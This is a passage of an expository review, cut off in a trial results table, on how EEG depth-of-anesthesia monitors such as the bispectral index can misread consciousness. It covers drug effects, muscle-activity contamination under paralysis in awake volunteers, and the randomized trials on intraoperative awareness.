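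A defender of the calibration can accept all of this and still argue that dreaming is no problem for surgery as long as the patient does not feel the knife, and that answering a voice is a reasonable test of whether a healthy, willing, unparalyzed volunteer is connected to the outside world. Patients who are connected but silent are more troubling. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a person answering a command must perceive it, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working motor pathway. A failure at any of these steps produces the same silence. Even without paralysis, some anesthetics block working memory near the dose that causes unconsciousness, so patients may not respond because they immediately forget what they were supposed to do (Alkire, 2008).

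The calibration data had no category for people who were conscious but unresponsive. If any of the volunteers heard the investigator but did not answer, the fit counted their EEG as an example of unconsciousness, and a similar EEG in a surgical patient would get a low index value.

The fit also could not separate the effects of losing consciousness on the EEG from the drug's other effects on it. As the dose rose, the volunteers became less responsive and their EEGs changed, but some of these changes may have had nothing to do with consciousness. These changes would still have predicted the sedation score, because both depended on the dose. This does little harm while patients receive the same kinds of drug as the volunteers, but it matters when a drug alters consciousness and the EEG in different proportions.

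### Drugs that change the EEG in other ways

Ketamine is the best-known case. Most anesthetics strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and the EEG slows in an orderly way as the dose rises. Ketamine mainly blocks a receptor for the excitatory transmitter glutamate. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) describes a leading model in which low concentrations act first on inhibitory cells, releasing other cortical cells from inhibition. A single injection of an anesthetic dose produces bursts of activity at about 27 to 40 Hz, alternating with slow waves. The BIS formula scores fast activity as light sedation, so adding ketamine to propofol or an anesthetic gas can keep the index high or raise it even though the patient is getting more anesthetic.

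Lersch and colleagues report this in a 51-year-old man having cataract surgery. His monitor was a Narcotrend, a competitor of the BIS that also uses a scale from 0 to 100. The index fell from above 90 to below 20 after he received propofol and alfentanil, then rose to above 60 after a dose of ketamine. Lersch and colleagues judge that he was adequately anesthetized. This is one patient on a different monitor, and some of the rise may have come from the propofol wearing off. An anesthesiologist who relied on the number alone might have given him more of the hypnotic drug, a mistake Chauhan and Khan warn against.

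A high index under ketamine wrongly indicates that the patient is responsive, but it may partly reflect consciousness. Ketamine patients often have dreams and hallucinations as they recover, and some may have been having experiences before that, while unaware of the operating room.

Nitrous oxide produces the opposite kind of mismatch. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an essay in an anesthesiology newsletter, the gas is a significant anesthetic but has little or no effect on the EEG. If a patient breathing sevoflurane and nitrous oxide has a BIS of 50 and the nitrous oxide runs out, she loses part of her anesthetic, but her BIS may hardly change. Some of the recordings used to build version 3.0 came from people who had received nitrous oxide, but that would not have helped much, because no choice of weights can recover a drug's effect from a signal the drug doesn't change.

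The index also describes only the state of the cortex at the moment of recording and does not measure how easily a stimulus could change it. Natural sleep slows the EEG too, and the same essay imagines a sleeper and an anesthetized patient who both have a BIS of 60. A scalpel would wake the sleeper at once, while the patient would usually stay unconscious. Dexmedetomidine acts on the brain's own arousal system and produces a state close to non-REM sleep, from which people are fairly easy to rouse. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* reports waking volunteers while their drug exposure stayed constant and comparing their brain activity before and after. A low index under dexmedetomidine may therefore reflect the patient's present state accurately but still be a misleading guide to what will happen at the first incision.

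The best measurements are for remimazolam, a newer short-acting sedative. In *Comparative analysis of the effect of electromyogram to bispectral index*, Xin, Ma and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 28 patients to remimazolam or propofol for colon polyp removal. The anesthesiologist kept both groups at the same level of sedation, at which patients responded only to a painful squeeze or not at all. The mean BIS was 69.8 with remimazolam and 59.7 with propofol. Signal quality stayed above 90, so the monitor showed no sign of a problem. Muscle activity was also higher with remimazolam, but according to the trial's regression, that would explain only about 2 of the 10 points. The EEG itself was faster with remimazolam, with a spectral edge of 21.3 Hz against 18.6 Hz.

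The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 14 patients. *Comparison of Remimazolam and Propofol for Sedation in Endoscopic Retrograde Cholangiopancreatography*, a meta-analysis, pooled three studies with 350 patients and found a difference of 5 points, but the results varied so much between studies that the difference could plausibly be reversed in a new setting.

Remimazolam is a benzodiazepine, a class of sedatives that tends to increase fast EEG activity. Midazolam, the calibration drug with the lowest Pk of the three, is also a benzodiazepine. *Utility of BIS for sedation management during monitored anaesthesia care* (Parida, 2010) noted the same pattern in the comparison of sedatives that found so much overlap between responders and nonresponders. The BIS often fell below 60 with sevoflurane or propofol but never below 65 with midazolam, even though several midazolam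 patients were unresponsive. The 1997 study pooled its three drugs because it found no significant differences between them, but its groups were so small that it could easily have missed one.

Surgical patients rarely receive a single drug. Iselin-Chaves, Flaishon and colleagues (1998) extended the calibration to a combination by giving 40 volunteers propofol with or without alfentanil. According to the 1997 study, early work on combinations suggested that people lost consciousness at a slightly higher BIS than with one drug. A threshold calibrated on one drug would then err on the safe side, but many patients receive mixtures much more complex than two drugs.

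### Old age and electrical interference

The evidence on old age is weaker. Lersch and colleagues say that EEG changes from brain shrinkage may cause errors in very old patients, as may the immature EEG in children under two, but they also report that age mostly has little effect on the Narcotrend index. *Evaluation of Bispectral Index time delay in response to anesthesia induction* (Ferreira, Mendes and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the EEG under anesthesia changes considerably with age, but says that neither the manufacturer nor the literature gives any sign that this affects the Bispectral Index. Changes in frequency bands probably have some effect on a formula built from ratios between those bands, which makes an error plausible but doesn't show that one occurs. The volunteer study can't settle the question because it excluded anyone with a neurological disorder or serious illness.

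Even a small voltage from an electrical device can change the index if it falls between 40 and 47 Hz, because the index depends heavily on the weak activity in that band. Random noise raised the BIS in Connor's emulator tests. Similar interference would make a patient look too awake, which risks an overdose more than unnoticed consciousness. It could also endanger a conscious patient indirectly, because staff who have learned to blame high readings on equipment may dismiss a real one. The calibration offers no protection against interference, since the volunteers wore electrodes glued to a prepared scalp and the developers discarded contaminated EEG before fitting the model.

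### A flat curve and a late number

Another weakness, even with propofol or a standard gas, is that the index responds unevenly to dose. Lersch and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve with a long plateau beyond the loss of consciousness. On the plateau, large changes in dose barely move the index, though their effects are visible in the raw EEG. Patients lose and regain consciousness near the plateau's edge, where a small change in dose moves the index a lot. A steady reading of 45 can therefore come from a patient well inside the plateau or from one close to the edge. Lersch and colleagues warn that patients near the edge can wake unexpectedly after a minimal reduction in dose.

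When the BIS does change, it lags behind the drug's expected effect. The manufacturer gives a processing delay of 5 to 10 seconds, but Ferreira and colleagues found a longer lag in 45 neurosurgical patients as they went under with propofol, followed by the opioid remifentanil. They used the infusion rates to estimate how much drug had reached each patient's brain, and from that predicted the BIS. The monitor's reading trailed the prediction by 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds. The lag was under 10 seconds in only two patients.

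Some of that delay may not come from the monitor. As Ferreira and colleagues recognize, if the model assumes that propofol reaches the brain sooner than it does, the BIS will seem late even if the monitor has no delay. They also studied patients going under, whereas the more worrying delay occurs on waking. Two earlier experiments that they describe avoid both problems by playing EEG signals directly into the monitor. When the signal switched abruptly from general anesthesia to wakefulness, the BIS took 30 seconds to catch up with artificial signals and 25 seconds with recorded ones. Some other transitions took about a minute. In a less formal demonstration, a video from Washington University shows the monitor still displaying a BIS more than ten seconds after someone cut through the sensor with scissors.

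In half a minute, a surgeon can make an incision and the patient can wake in pain while the monitor still shows 50. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the patient may already have suffered pain and psychological trauma by the time the number rises, though they think she is unlikely to remember it. Some researchers have claimed that forming a memory requires at least five minutes with a BIS above 60. In the B-Aware trial, the two patients in the BIS group who reported awareness had spent five and nine minutes above that level. Two patients are weak evidence for a minimum, and the argument applies only to whether patients remember, not to whether they feel pain.

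### Recall at values below 60

Delay cannot easily explain every miss. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* acknowledges that published case reports and clinical trials include patients who were aware during surgery with a BIS below 60. The 2008 trial mentioned at the start had such patients. Investigators have to work out carefully when the remembered event happened, because a patient who recalls voices may have heard them while going under or waking up, when the BIS was higher. The evidence for awareness at a low BIS is more convincing when the patient remembers something that can be timed, such as a remark the surgeon made halfway through.

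In the volunteer study, one man had been breathing 1 percent isoflurane for at least 11 minutes and did not react when an investigator squeezed his trapezius. His BIS was 35 when he was presented with the word "snake". He later picked the word from a list, though he did not remember hearing it. The investigators assumed he had guessed, but could not rule out an unconscious memory of the word. This was not a case of awareness, and one correct pick is weak evidence even of unconscious memory. But it was enough to flatten the curve relating memory to BIS for isoflurane, which suggests how few observations the calibration had at depths typical of surgery.

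Awareness at a BIS below 60 is quite uncommon, and the essay takes this to suggest that the algorithm works, even if imperfectly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because awareness with recall is uncommon at any BIS. Even a useless index could produce the same pattern. If it showed a value below 60 for 90 percent of patients regardless of their state, and 10 of 10,000 patients were aware and remembered it, about nine of those 10 would have a low reading. That is fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all patients, so anesthesiologists would see such cases very rarely and might well conclude that the index was reliable. A better test is the share of aware patients with a reading above 60. The essay's other argument, that at least six trials found less awareness with BIS monitoring, is stronger, though it depends on what care the comparison patients received.

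A second defense of the index is that nobody should read the number in isolation. The essay stresses that clinicians must know which drugs the patient has had, and Chauhan and Khan recommend also looking at the raw EEG, the doses and the clinical signs. This advice is sound, and it works reasonably well for ketamine, because an anesthesiologist who has just injected it knows which way the index will err. But it also gives up much of what made the index attractive. The 1997 study singled out the similar results with three different drugs as its most important finding, because a single scale that works for every drug spares the anesthesiologist from making corrections.

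Lersch and colleagues report that the index varies widely between people at the same concentration of anesthetic, which makes it hard to set one target range that is valid for everyone. An anesthesiologist can look up how ketamine affects the BIS, but usually can't know beforehand that a given patient will still be awake at a reading of 50.

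## Awake volunteers under paralysis: how much of the reading comes from muscle

In the 1997 calibration study, the developers fitted the BIS to volunteers who had received no neuromuscular blocker, but anesthesiologists mostly use it on patients whose muscles are paralyzed by one. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, put the share of general anesthetics that include a blocker at 62 percent. They add that blockers often last longer than the anesthetic, so a patient can wake while still paralyzed.

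The direct way to test whether muscle activity affects the reading is to paralyze someone who has had no anesthetic and watch the monitor. The person stays conscious throughout, so an index of consciousness should not change.

### Messner's three volunteers and Schuller's ten

Researchers had earlier paralyzed awake volunteers to study muscles and breathing. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an essay by the anesthesiologist Andrew Bowdle, describes several of these experiments. In one from 1989, six people, some of them investigators, took a curare-type drug to test how well they could swallow and keep their airway open.

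In Bowdle's account, Messner and colleagues were the first to add a depth monitor. In 2003, three of them took succinylcholine, a fast, short-acting blocker, while a BIS monitor recorded from their foreheads and a separate device measured the EMG of their facial muscles. Their BIS was 96 or 97 beforehand. It fell during the paralysis, with each person's lowest reading between 9 and 64, and rose again as the drug wore off.

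In the versions of the software that Connor and Lee studied, only burst suppression produces a BIS as low as 9, which corresponds to an EEG that is flat about 80 percent of the time. An awake EEG has low amplitude, so once the muscle activity had gone, the monitor may have misclassified it as suppressed. Messner's team kept no record of the raw EEG, so nobody can check this. They also tested only themselves, on an early version of the software (3.31).

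Peter Schuller and colleagues in Australia repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers who all worked in anesthesia. Each received succinylcholine and then rocuronium, a longer-acting blocker. The isolated forearm technique let them answer questions with hand signals while the rest of the body was paralyzed. Two newer BIS monitors recorded alongside a conventional 22-channel EEG. At the end, the team reversed the rocuronium with sugammadex.

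The BIS fell with both drugs. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, Bowdle's second essay, gives a median of 66 with succinylcholine (the middle half of the values fell between 60 and 75) and 73 with rocuronium (between 66 and 77). The index dropped to about 80 almost immediately, then dropped sharply again several minutes later. The lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers spent several minutes below 60. The index did not return to its starting level until the volunteers could move again.

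Schuller's team reported that the raw EEG did not change, apart from the loss of muscle artifacts and eye movements. This makes it very unlikely that the volunteers had become drowsy or that the drugs had reached the brain. An anesthesiologist who looked at the waves instead of the monitor's number would still have seen that the volunteers were awake.

The medians are less alarming than the lowest readings, because an anesthesiologist who aims for 40 to 60 and sees 66 would probably give more hypnotic. That is the right response to an awake patient, even if she doesn't know how awake the patient is. With succinylcholine, though, about a quarter of the values were 60 or below, which would give her no reason to act. Even a reading of 66 is weak evidence of whether a patient is conscious, since half of the volunteers in the calibration study were unconscious at a BIS of 67.

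Surgical patients may also get lower readings than the volunteers, who had taken no hypnotic. A patient who wakes during an operation usually still has some anesthetic in her brain, which slows the EEG. This slowing could lower the index on top of the drop caused by losing muscle activity, although pain might raise it.

Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) published the volunteers' accounts separately in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*. They noted that blockers are implicated in almost all cases of accidental awareness, yet hardly anyone had studied what the drugs feel like. According to Bowdle's summary, succinylcholine felt like a profound heaviness, while rocuronium felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was common with both drugs, and one volunteer said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die". The volunteers were specialists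 who had agreed to the experiment, knew how long it would last and had a free hand to signal with.

### The same recordings in two other monitors

Schuller's team had kept the volunteers' raw EEG, so they could replay it into other monitors. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023) did this with a device that works on a different principle from the BIS. It measures spectral entropy, which is high when a signal's power is spread evenly across frequencies and low when a few frequencies dominate, as in the slow, regular EEG of an anesthetized patient. According to the medical reference StatPearls (2024), the monitor reports two values: Response Entropy, which combines the EEG with the EMG, and State Entropy, which is supposed to represent the cortex alone.

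Paralysis lowered both Response Entropy and State Entropy, but if that division had worked, only Response Entropy would have fallen. State Entropy went below 60, the usual upper limit for general anesthesia, in eight of nine rocuronium trials and nine of ten succinylcholine trials. When muscle activity overlaps the frequencies an index uses, some of it will affect the index, even if the manufacturer meant to exclude it.

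The team played each recording 30 times, and the monitor did not give exactly the same output each time. They traced this mainly to where the monitor was in an internal cycle when the recording started. Two anesthesiologists with identical patients could therefore see somewhat different numbers for no medical reason.

The next device was the Conox, which also reports two indices, qCON for the level of consciousness and qNOX for the likely response to painful stimulation. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025), the qCON fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials and the qNOX in 11. These counts make the failure look more constant than it was, because they include trials in which the index fell below 60 only briefly. Over all the periods of paralysis, 42 percent of the qCON values were below 60, the upper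 limit of the range for general anesthesia.

The replays show that the problem is not limited to one company's formula. But all three monitors analyzed the same ten volunteers, so if those volunteers had unusually shallow EEGs or unusually active forehead muscles, the results from every monitor would be biased in the same way.

Surgical data on the Conox point the same way. Linassi, Vide and colleagues (2024), in *Relationships between the qNOX, qCON, burst suppression ratio, and muscle activity index*, compared the monitor's outputs second by second over about 19 hours of surgery in 14 patients. A qCON above 80, which indicates an awake patient, occurred only when there was substantial EMG activity. They fitted a straight line through the patients' data:

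qCON = 33.0 + 0.55 × EMG

EMG here is the monitor's own muscle index. With no muscle activity, the line gives a qCON of 33, below the 40 to 60 that the manufacturer recommends for surgery. This relationship alone would prove little, because patients tense their muscles as they wake, so qCON and EMG would rise together even if the monitor ignored muscle completely. In Schuller's recordings, the volunteers stayed awake while their muscles were paralyzed, which separates the effect of muscle activity from that of wakefulness.

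### A worked example of muscle loss

Lee and colleagues' model of the BIS can show how a reading might collapse when nothing has happened in the brain. In this invented example, a volunteer has no burst suppression and a spectral edge of 19 Hz throughout. Before the blocker, her EMG is 45 decibels and her relative beta ratio is 0 (equal power in the two bands). Her EMG is above the threshold of 34.2 decibels and her ratio is above −0.7, so the equation for the 78–98 range applies:

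BIS = 65.2 − (1.97 × 0) + (0.88 × 19) + (7.89 × 0) − (0.07 × 45) = 78.8

The blocker then lowers the EMG to 28 decibels, a fiftyfold drop in muscle power. Muscle had also been contributing to the 30–47 Hz band, so the relative beta ratio falls to −0.8, and the faster band now has about a sixth of the power of the slower one. With the EMG below its threshold, a spectral edge between 14.8 and 20.2 Hz and no suppression, the reading belongs in the 41–61 range:

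BIS = −57.6 − (3.01 × 0) + (3.84 × 19) − (8.70 × −0.8) + (0.96 × 28) = 49.2

The index has gone from about 79 to 49, the middle of the target range, and the volunteer is as awake as before.

Changing one input at a time shows that most of the drop in this model comes from the EMG. If the relative beta ratio fell to −0.8 but the EMG stayed at 45 decibels, the model would still give 69. If the EMG fell to 28 decibels and the ratio stayed at 0, it would give 42. The EMG has this large effect partly because it determines which equation applies. With the ratio at −0.8, lowering the EMG from 35 to 34 decibels reduces the result from 65 to 55. The second, sharp drop that Schuller's team saw might reflect a similar switch in the real software, though nobody has shown that it does.

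The falls that Schuller measured usually stopped well above 49, with medians of 66 and 73. The model's starting value is also lower than a real monitor's would be, since Messner's volunteers began at 96 or 97. The model's use of the EMG doesn't show that the monitor's own calculation uses it. Lee and colleagues looked for the inputs that best predicted the BIS in ordinary surgery, where muscle activity and wakefulness nearly always come and go together, so the EMG could predict the BIS well either way.

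### A test that separates muscle from sedation

The same confusion could affect almost any proposed EEG measure of consciousness. Researchers usually test such a measure by comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep or anesthetized. Muscle activity also differs between these groups, so a measure that responded only to muscle would pass the test.

Halder and colleagues could distinguish the two using recordings that a laboratory at Flinders University in Australia had made for other purposes between 2006 and 2008. Each volunteer wore 115 electrodes on the scalp. Ten people signed up, but four could not tolerate being awake for the insertion of a laryngeal mask, a breathing tube that sits in the throat. The remaining six were five men and one woman.

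The investigators first recorded each volunteer resting with eyes closed. They then put a cuff on one arm and injected cisatracurium, a blocker, and a ventilator took over the breathing. During this second recording the volunteers were fully awake and could signal with the free hand for up to 18 minutes, after which the arm could no longer do without its blood supply. Finally, with the paralysis still in effect, the investigators gave propofol and recorded again. From these sessions, Halder and colleagues took two minutes in each of three states:

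- awake and unparalyzed
- awake and paralyzed
- sedated and paralyzed

The two awake states should differ only in muscle activity, and the two paralyzed states only in sedation. A measure of awareness should therefore stay the same between the awake states and change between the paralyzed ones.

They cut each two-minute stretch into overlapping five-second segments and trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to label each segment as aware or unaware. They trained it only on segments from the awake, unparalyzed state and the sedated state, as in the usual kind of test. They then tested it on segments from all three states in a volunteer left out of the training, and repeated the process so that each of the six volunteers was left out once.

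One of the measures was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which estimates how unpredictable a signal is. Software converts the signal into a string of zeros and ones, according to whether it is above or below a threshold, and counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string. In one common version, the 16-digit string 0101010101010101 needs three patterns: a 0, a 1, and a repetition of what came before. The string 0001101001000101 is the same length but needs six. Researchers have found that the EEG becomes more repetitive under propofol. The measure also has more theory behind it than most, since several accounts of consciousness associate being conscious with a varied repertoire of brain activity.

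Complexity did almost perfectly on the usual test, but its classifier labeled none of the awake, paralyzed segments as aware. Alpha power, the strength of the 8–13 Hz rhythm, did best in the main analysis, with 93 percent of those segments labeled as aware. The table also includes two results from a wider search through 55 measures.

| Measure | Awake-paralyzed segments labeled aware | 95% confidence interval |
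|---|---|---|
| Alpha power (8–13 Hz) | 93% | 44–97% |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity, 13–26 Hz only | 64% | 19–81% |
| 95 percent spectral edge | 4% | 0–39% |
| Gamma power (26–45 Hz) | 1% | 0–39% |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity, all frequencies | 0% | 0–39% |

Average complexity was 0.84 when the volunteers were awake and unparalyzed, 0.62 when they were awake and paralyzed, and 0.55 when they were sedated. Paralysis alone accounts for about three quarters of the total fall. A classifier trained only on the two extremes would place its boundary roughly halfway between them, near 0.70, which puts the awake, paralyzed volunteers on the sedated side. Average alpha power, on a logarithmic scale, went from −12.27 to −12.20 with paralysis and then to −11.63 with sedation, so a boundary halfway between the extremes puts the awake, paralyzed volunteers on the awake side.

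The frequency and location of the changes also point to muscle. The two awake states looked much alike below 15 Hz. Complexity fell most at electrodes around the edge of the scalp, close to the large muscles of the head, and gamma power fell more than twice as much on the left side as in the center. Muscle fibers produce fast, irregular bursts that make a signal harder to predict, so a tense jaw or forehead raises the complexity of the recording whatever the cortex is doing.

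Some of the team had developed their own marker, based on how activity at one electrode predicts activity at others. They had restricted it to slow rhythms to try to avoid the EMG, but it also mislabeled awake, paralyzed volunteers. Training the classifier on examples of awake paralysis did not remove the errors, which suggests that the two paralyzed states overlap on many of these measures.

### How far six volunteers can take the argument

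The confidence intervals are wide because the study had only six people. Each volunteer supplied 47 segments per state, but segments from one person resemble each other and add little independent evidence. Complexity produced no correct labels, yet the data are compatible with a true rate of correct labels as high as 39 percent. For alpha power, the true rate could be anywhere from slightly worse than a coin toss to nearly perfect. Complexity fell with paralysis in every volunteer, which is enough to show that the worst measures fail badly, but the study can't show that alpha power is safe.

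There are other reasons to doubt alpha power. Propofol usually strengthens the alpha rhythm at the front of the head, so the classifier learned to treat strong alpha as a sign of unawareness. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that other anesthetics affect alpha differently, and that about 4 percent of patients in one set of recordings under sevoflurane or desflurane had no visible alpha rhythm. A classifier trained on propofol might label such a patient awake. They also see no theoretical reason why alpha should be particularly important for awareness, and they warn against generalizing from their result.

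The best of the 55 measures in the wider search was a summary of power between 1 and 20 Hz, with an overall accuracy of 93 to 95 percent across the three states. It makes sense that a measure confined to low frequencies would do well, but some of its success is almost certainly luck, because it was picked from so many candidates using data from only six people.

The sedated state is the weakest part of the design. The investigators gave propofol so that the volunteers could tolerate the breathing tube until the blocker wore off, and they chose a dose that matched deep sedation, which is lighter than surgical anesthesia. One volunteer had persistently high blood pressure during this phase, and another needed repeated dose increases because he seemed inadequately sedated. By then the cuff was off and the arm was paralyzed like the rest of the body, so the volunteers could not signal whether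 they were awake. None of the six remembered anything afterwards, but propofol blocks memory. Because of a protocol error, one of them had also received a drug to reverse the paralysis before the sedated recording.

Some of the "unaware" segments may therefore have come from conscious people. If so, even an accurate measure could show little difference between the sedated volunteers and the awake, paralyzed ones, and the classifier's 0 percent would partly reflect bad labels. Complexity would still be unreliable as a measure of awareness, because it fell from 0.84 to 0.62 between two states in which the volunteers were certainly awake. That comparison doesn't use the propofol recordings.

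### Does the index use muscle on purpose?

Halder and colleagues write that commercial indices such as the BIS and Entropy "explicitly" use the EMG in their algorithms. This is correct for Response Entropy, whose designers deliberately included muscle activity, but the claim goes beyond the evidence for the BIS. Messner's and Schuller's experiments show that the BIS number depends on muscle activity, but they cannot show whether its programmers intended that.

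In *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, Bowdle doubts that the monitor needs muscle activity to work. He reads Connor's reconstruction of the software as showing no deliberate use of the EMG, though he notes that Connor accepts that EMG and EEG signals overlap and that paralysis may lower the BIS. He also points out that the trials in which BIS monitoring reduced awareness allowed neuromuscular blockers, and cites two studies, by Dahaba and by Greif, in which paralyzing people already anesthetized with propofol had little or no effect on the index.

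The overlap between the EEG and the electrical activity of muscle (EMG) can explain most of the disagreement. Muscle produces voltage from about 30 to 300 Hz, according to *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, a randomized trial, and the BIS uses frequencies up to 47 Hz. An earlier analysis from the Flinders laboratory found muscle contamination at frequencies as low as 20 Hz. A formula that compares the fastest part of the EEG with the rest will count muscle activity as fast brain activity, even if no part of the software explicitly includes the EMG.

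An invented example shows how paralysis could change the relative beta ratio a lot in an awake person and hardly at all in an anesthetized one. Suppose the 11–20 Hz band has 10 units of power in both people. In the awake person, the cortex contributes 2 units to the 30–47 Hz band and muscle contributes 8, so the ratio is log10(10 ÷ 10), or 0. Paralysis removes the 8 units from muscle, and the ratio drops to log10(2 ÷ 10), or −0.70. In the anesthetized person, whose muscles have already relaxed, the cortex contributes 0.5 units and muscle only 0.1, so the ratio is −1.22 before paralysis and −1.30 after it.

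Measurements by Greif and his colleagues fit this explanation. When their ten volunteers received propofol, before any blocker, facial EMG fell from 47 to 27 decibels and the BIS fell from 95 to 40. The EMG change is a hundredfold drop in power, slightly more than in the worked example above. The investigators then used a blocker to produce seven levels of paralysis in random order. Neither the EMG nor the BIS differed significantly between levels, probably because almost no muscle activity was left to remove.

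So the studies in anesthetized people do not contradict the ones in awake people. They show that paralysis does not distort the index while the patient is deeply unconscious. The danger comes when a patient wakes. A blocker prevents the muscle tension that would otherwise push the index up along with any change in her EEG, leaving only the EEG to move the index. *The fundamental contribution of the electromyogram to a high bispectral index* (2019) sets out both the view that muscle is an artifact that falsely raises the BIS and the view that it is necessary for a high BIS, and each can be right about different patients.

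The BIS's calibration probably led it to rely on muscle activity. Every awake person in the volunteer study had working muscles, and discarding visibly contaminated EEG would not have removed the signal from their low, steady muscle tone. Any formula that picked up this signal would have fit the data better, so the BIS could come to rely on muscle without any engineer deciding to include it.

### Evidence from sedated and waking patients

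Paralysis might also lower the BIS by making the brain less active. Muscles contain stretch receptors that send signals to the brain and may help keep it aroused. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2019) call this the afferentation theory in *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram*. The effect could matter in a lightly sedated patient, but it explains Schuller's results poorly, because his volunteers stayed alert and their raw EEG did not change.

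Other researchers have tested the effect of muscle activity using recorded signals. They added EMG from a contracting forearm muscle to EEG from paralyzed, anesthetized patients, and played the mixture into a BIS monitor, a Conox and an Entropy monitor. All of the monitors' indices rose. Because the EEG was prerecorded, the added EMG must have raised them directly rather than through any change in arousal. With enough EMG added, the monitors rejected the signal as an artifact.

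The evidence from sedated patients is less clear. In the phase lag entropy trial, the BIS fell within four minutes of a dose of rocuronium, but it also fell after a placebo. Patients may have become more deeply sedated during that time, and without a placebo group the whole drop could have looked like an effect of rocuronium. When the investigators reversed the paralysis under general anesthesia, the EMG rose but the BIS did not, so a modest return of muscle activity evidently does not always raise the index. In the same trial, closing the eyes lowered both the BIS and the EMG in people who were fully awake, though closing the eyes also changes the EEG.

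The best evidence in the monitor's favor comes from patients who woke up while completely paralyzed. In *Changes of BIS and AEPex at the return of consciousness during emergence*, Kang, Scott and colleagues studied 15 people having minor surgery under propofol, and used the isolated forearm technique to detect when each regained consciousness. The mean BIS rose significantly at that point, even though the muscles could contribute almost nothing, so the EEG part of the calculation carries some information about waking. But some conscious patients had the same BIS values as other patients who were unconscious, so no single cutoff would have classified all 15 correctly. The study is a conference abstract that gives no individual values, so we can't tell how many waking patients a limit of 60 would have missed.

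Their result also helps explain how the BIS could reduce awareness in some trials and still miss awake patients. A monitor that responds weakly to waking will alert the anesthesiologist in some cases but not others. Very deep paralysis has recently become more common, now that sugammadex makes it easy to reverse. Bowdle argues that if paralysis made the monitors useless, awareness should have become more common too. He has seen no sign of an increase, but concedes that one might go unnoticed without a study designed to look for it.

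He proposes a trial that compares awareness with and without a depth monitor in patients who stay deeply paralyzed from the start of anesthesia until they are ready to wake. If the trial counted only remembered awareness, it would need about 47,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 1 case in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, by the standard calculation for comparing two rates. Repeating Kang's experiment with current monitors would need far fewer, because every patient eventually wakes and can signal the moment with the free hand.

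## Trials of the bispectral index against anesthetic gas monitoring

A depth monitor that misreads some patients could still prevent harm if it alerted the anesthesiologist to enough of the others. Five large randomized trials have tested whether BIS monitoring reduces awareness with recall. It did in the two trials that compared it with ordinary care, but it made no clear difference in the three that compared it with anesthetic gas alarms.

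### Five trials and two kinds of control group

B-Aware, the earliest of the five, enrolled patients from 2000 to 2002. According to *Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia* (2004), all 2,463 patients were adults at high risk of awareness, and nearly half were having heart surgery. In one group, the anesthesiologist adjusted the drugs to keep the BIS between 40 and 60. The other group wore the same sensor, but the monitor stayed off and the anesthesiologist worked as usual. The protocol set no alarm limits and most monitors ran with their alarms silent, so the BIS could help only when someone looked at the monitor.

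Patients had structured interviews a few hours after surgery, the next day and at 30 days. Neither the interviewers nor the panel of three anesthesiologists who judged the cases knew which group a patient was in. The panel confirmed 2 cases of awareness in the BIS group and 11 in the routine care group. This is the 82 percent reduction that Aspect took to the FDA, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 17 to 98 percent.

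A team at Washington University in St. Louis thought the comparison in B-Aware was too easy. Alex Evers, one of the team's investigators, said in WashU's *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness* that it was "like having a control group that got no treatment". His team ran B-Unaware, the 2008 trial described in *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index*. They randomly assigned 2,000 high-risk patients to one of two target ranges, a BIS of 40 to 60 or an end-tidal gas concentration of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC, with alarms set at both ends of each range. Each group had two definite cases of awareness.

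BAG-RECALL repeated the comparison on a larger scale. In *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population*, Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 6,041 patients in St. Louis, Chicago and Manitoba to the same two ranges, with audible alarms at the same limits. They expected the BIS to do better and designed the statistical test to look for that, but 7 patients in the BIS group had definite awareness, against 2 in the gas group.

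The Michigan Awareness Control Study enrolled patients regardless of their risk of awareness. Mashour, Tremper and Avidan (2009) explained why in *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness Control Study"*. In B-Aware, anesthesiologists had to monitor 138 high-risk patients to prevent one case, and that number would be much higher in ordinary patients. If the BIS prevented 82 percent of cases in a population where 1.5 patients in 1,000 are aware, preventing one case would take about 800 monitored operations. The hospitals' electronic record system paged anesthesiologists when the BIS rose above 60 in one group and when the gas fell below 0.5 MAC in the other. The investigators stopped the trial early because an interim analysis showed that it was unlikely to find a difference between the groups, and they published the results in 2012.

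*Bispectral index monitoring prevent awareness during total intravenous anesthesia* (2011) reports the Chinese trial, in which 5,228 adults received intravenous anesthesia only. All had a BIS monitor, but a cover hid the screen in the control group. The protocol recommended a BIS of 40 to 60 for patients whose screen was visible.

The table gives definite or confirmed cases. A negative difference favors the BIS. The intervals for the Michigan and Chinese trials come from the standard formula for the difference between two proportions. The B-Aware interval was converted from the trial's published interval for the number of patients needed to prevent one case.

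| Trial | Patients | Control group | Aware, BIS group | Aware, control group | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware (2004) | High risk | Routine care | 2 of 1,225 | 11 of 1,238 | −0.74 (−1.30 to −0.16) |
| B-Unaware (2008) | High risk | Gas alarms, 0.7–1.3 MAC | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 | 0 (−0.56 to 0.57) |
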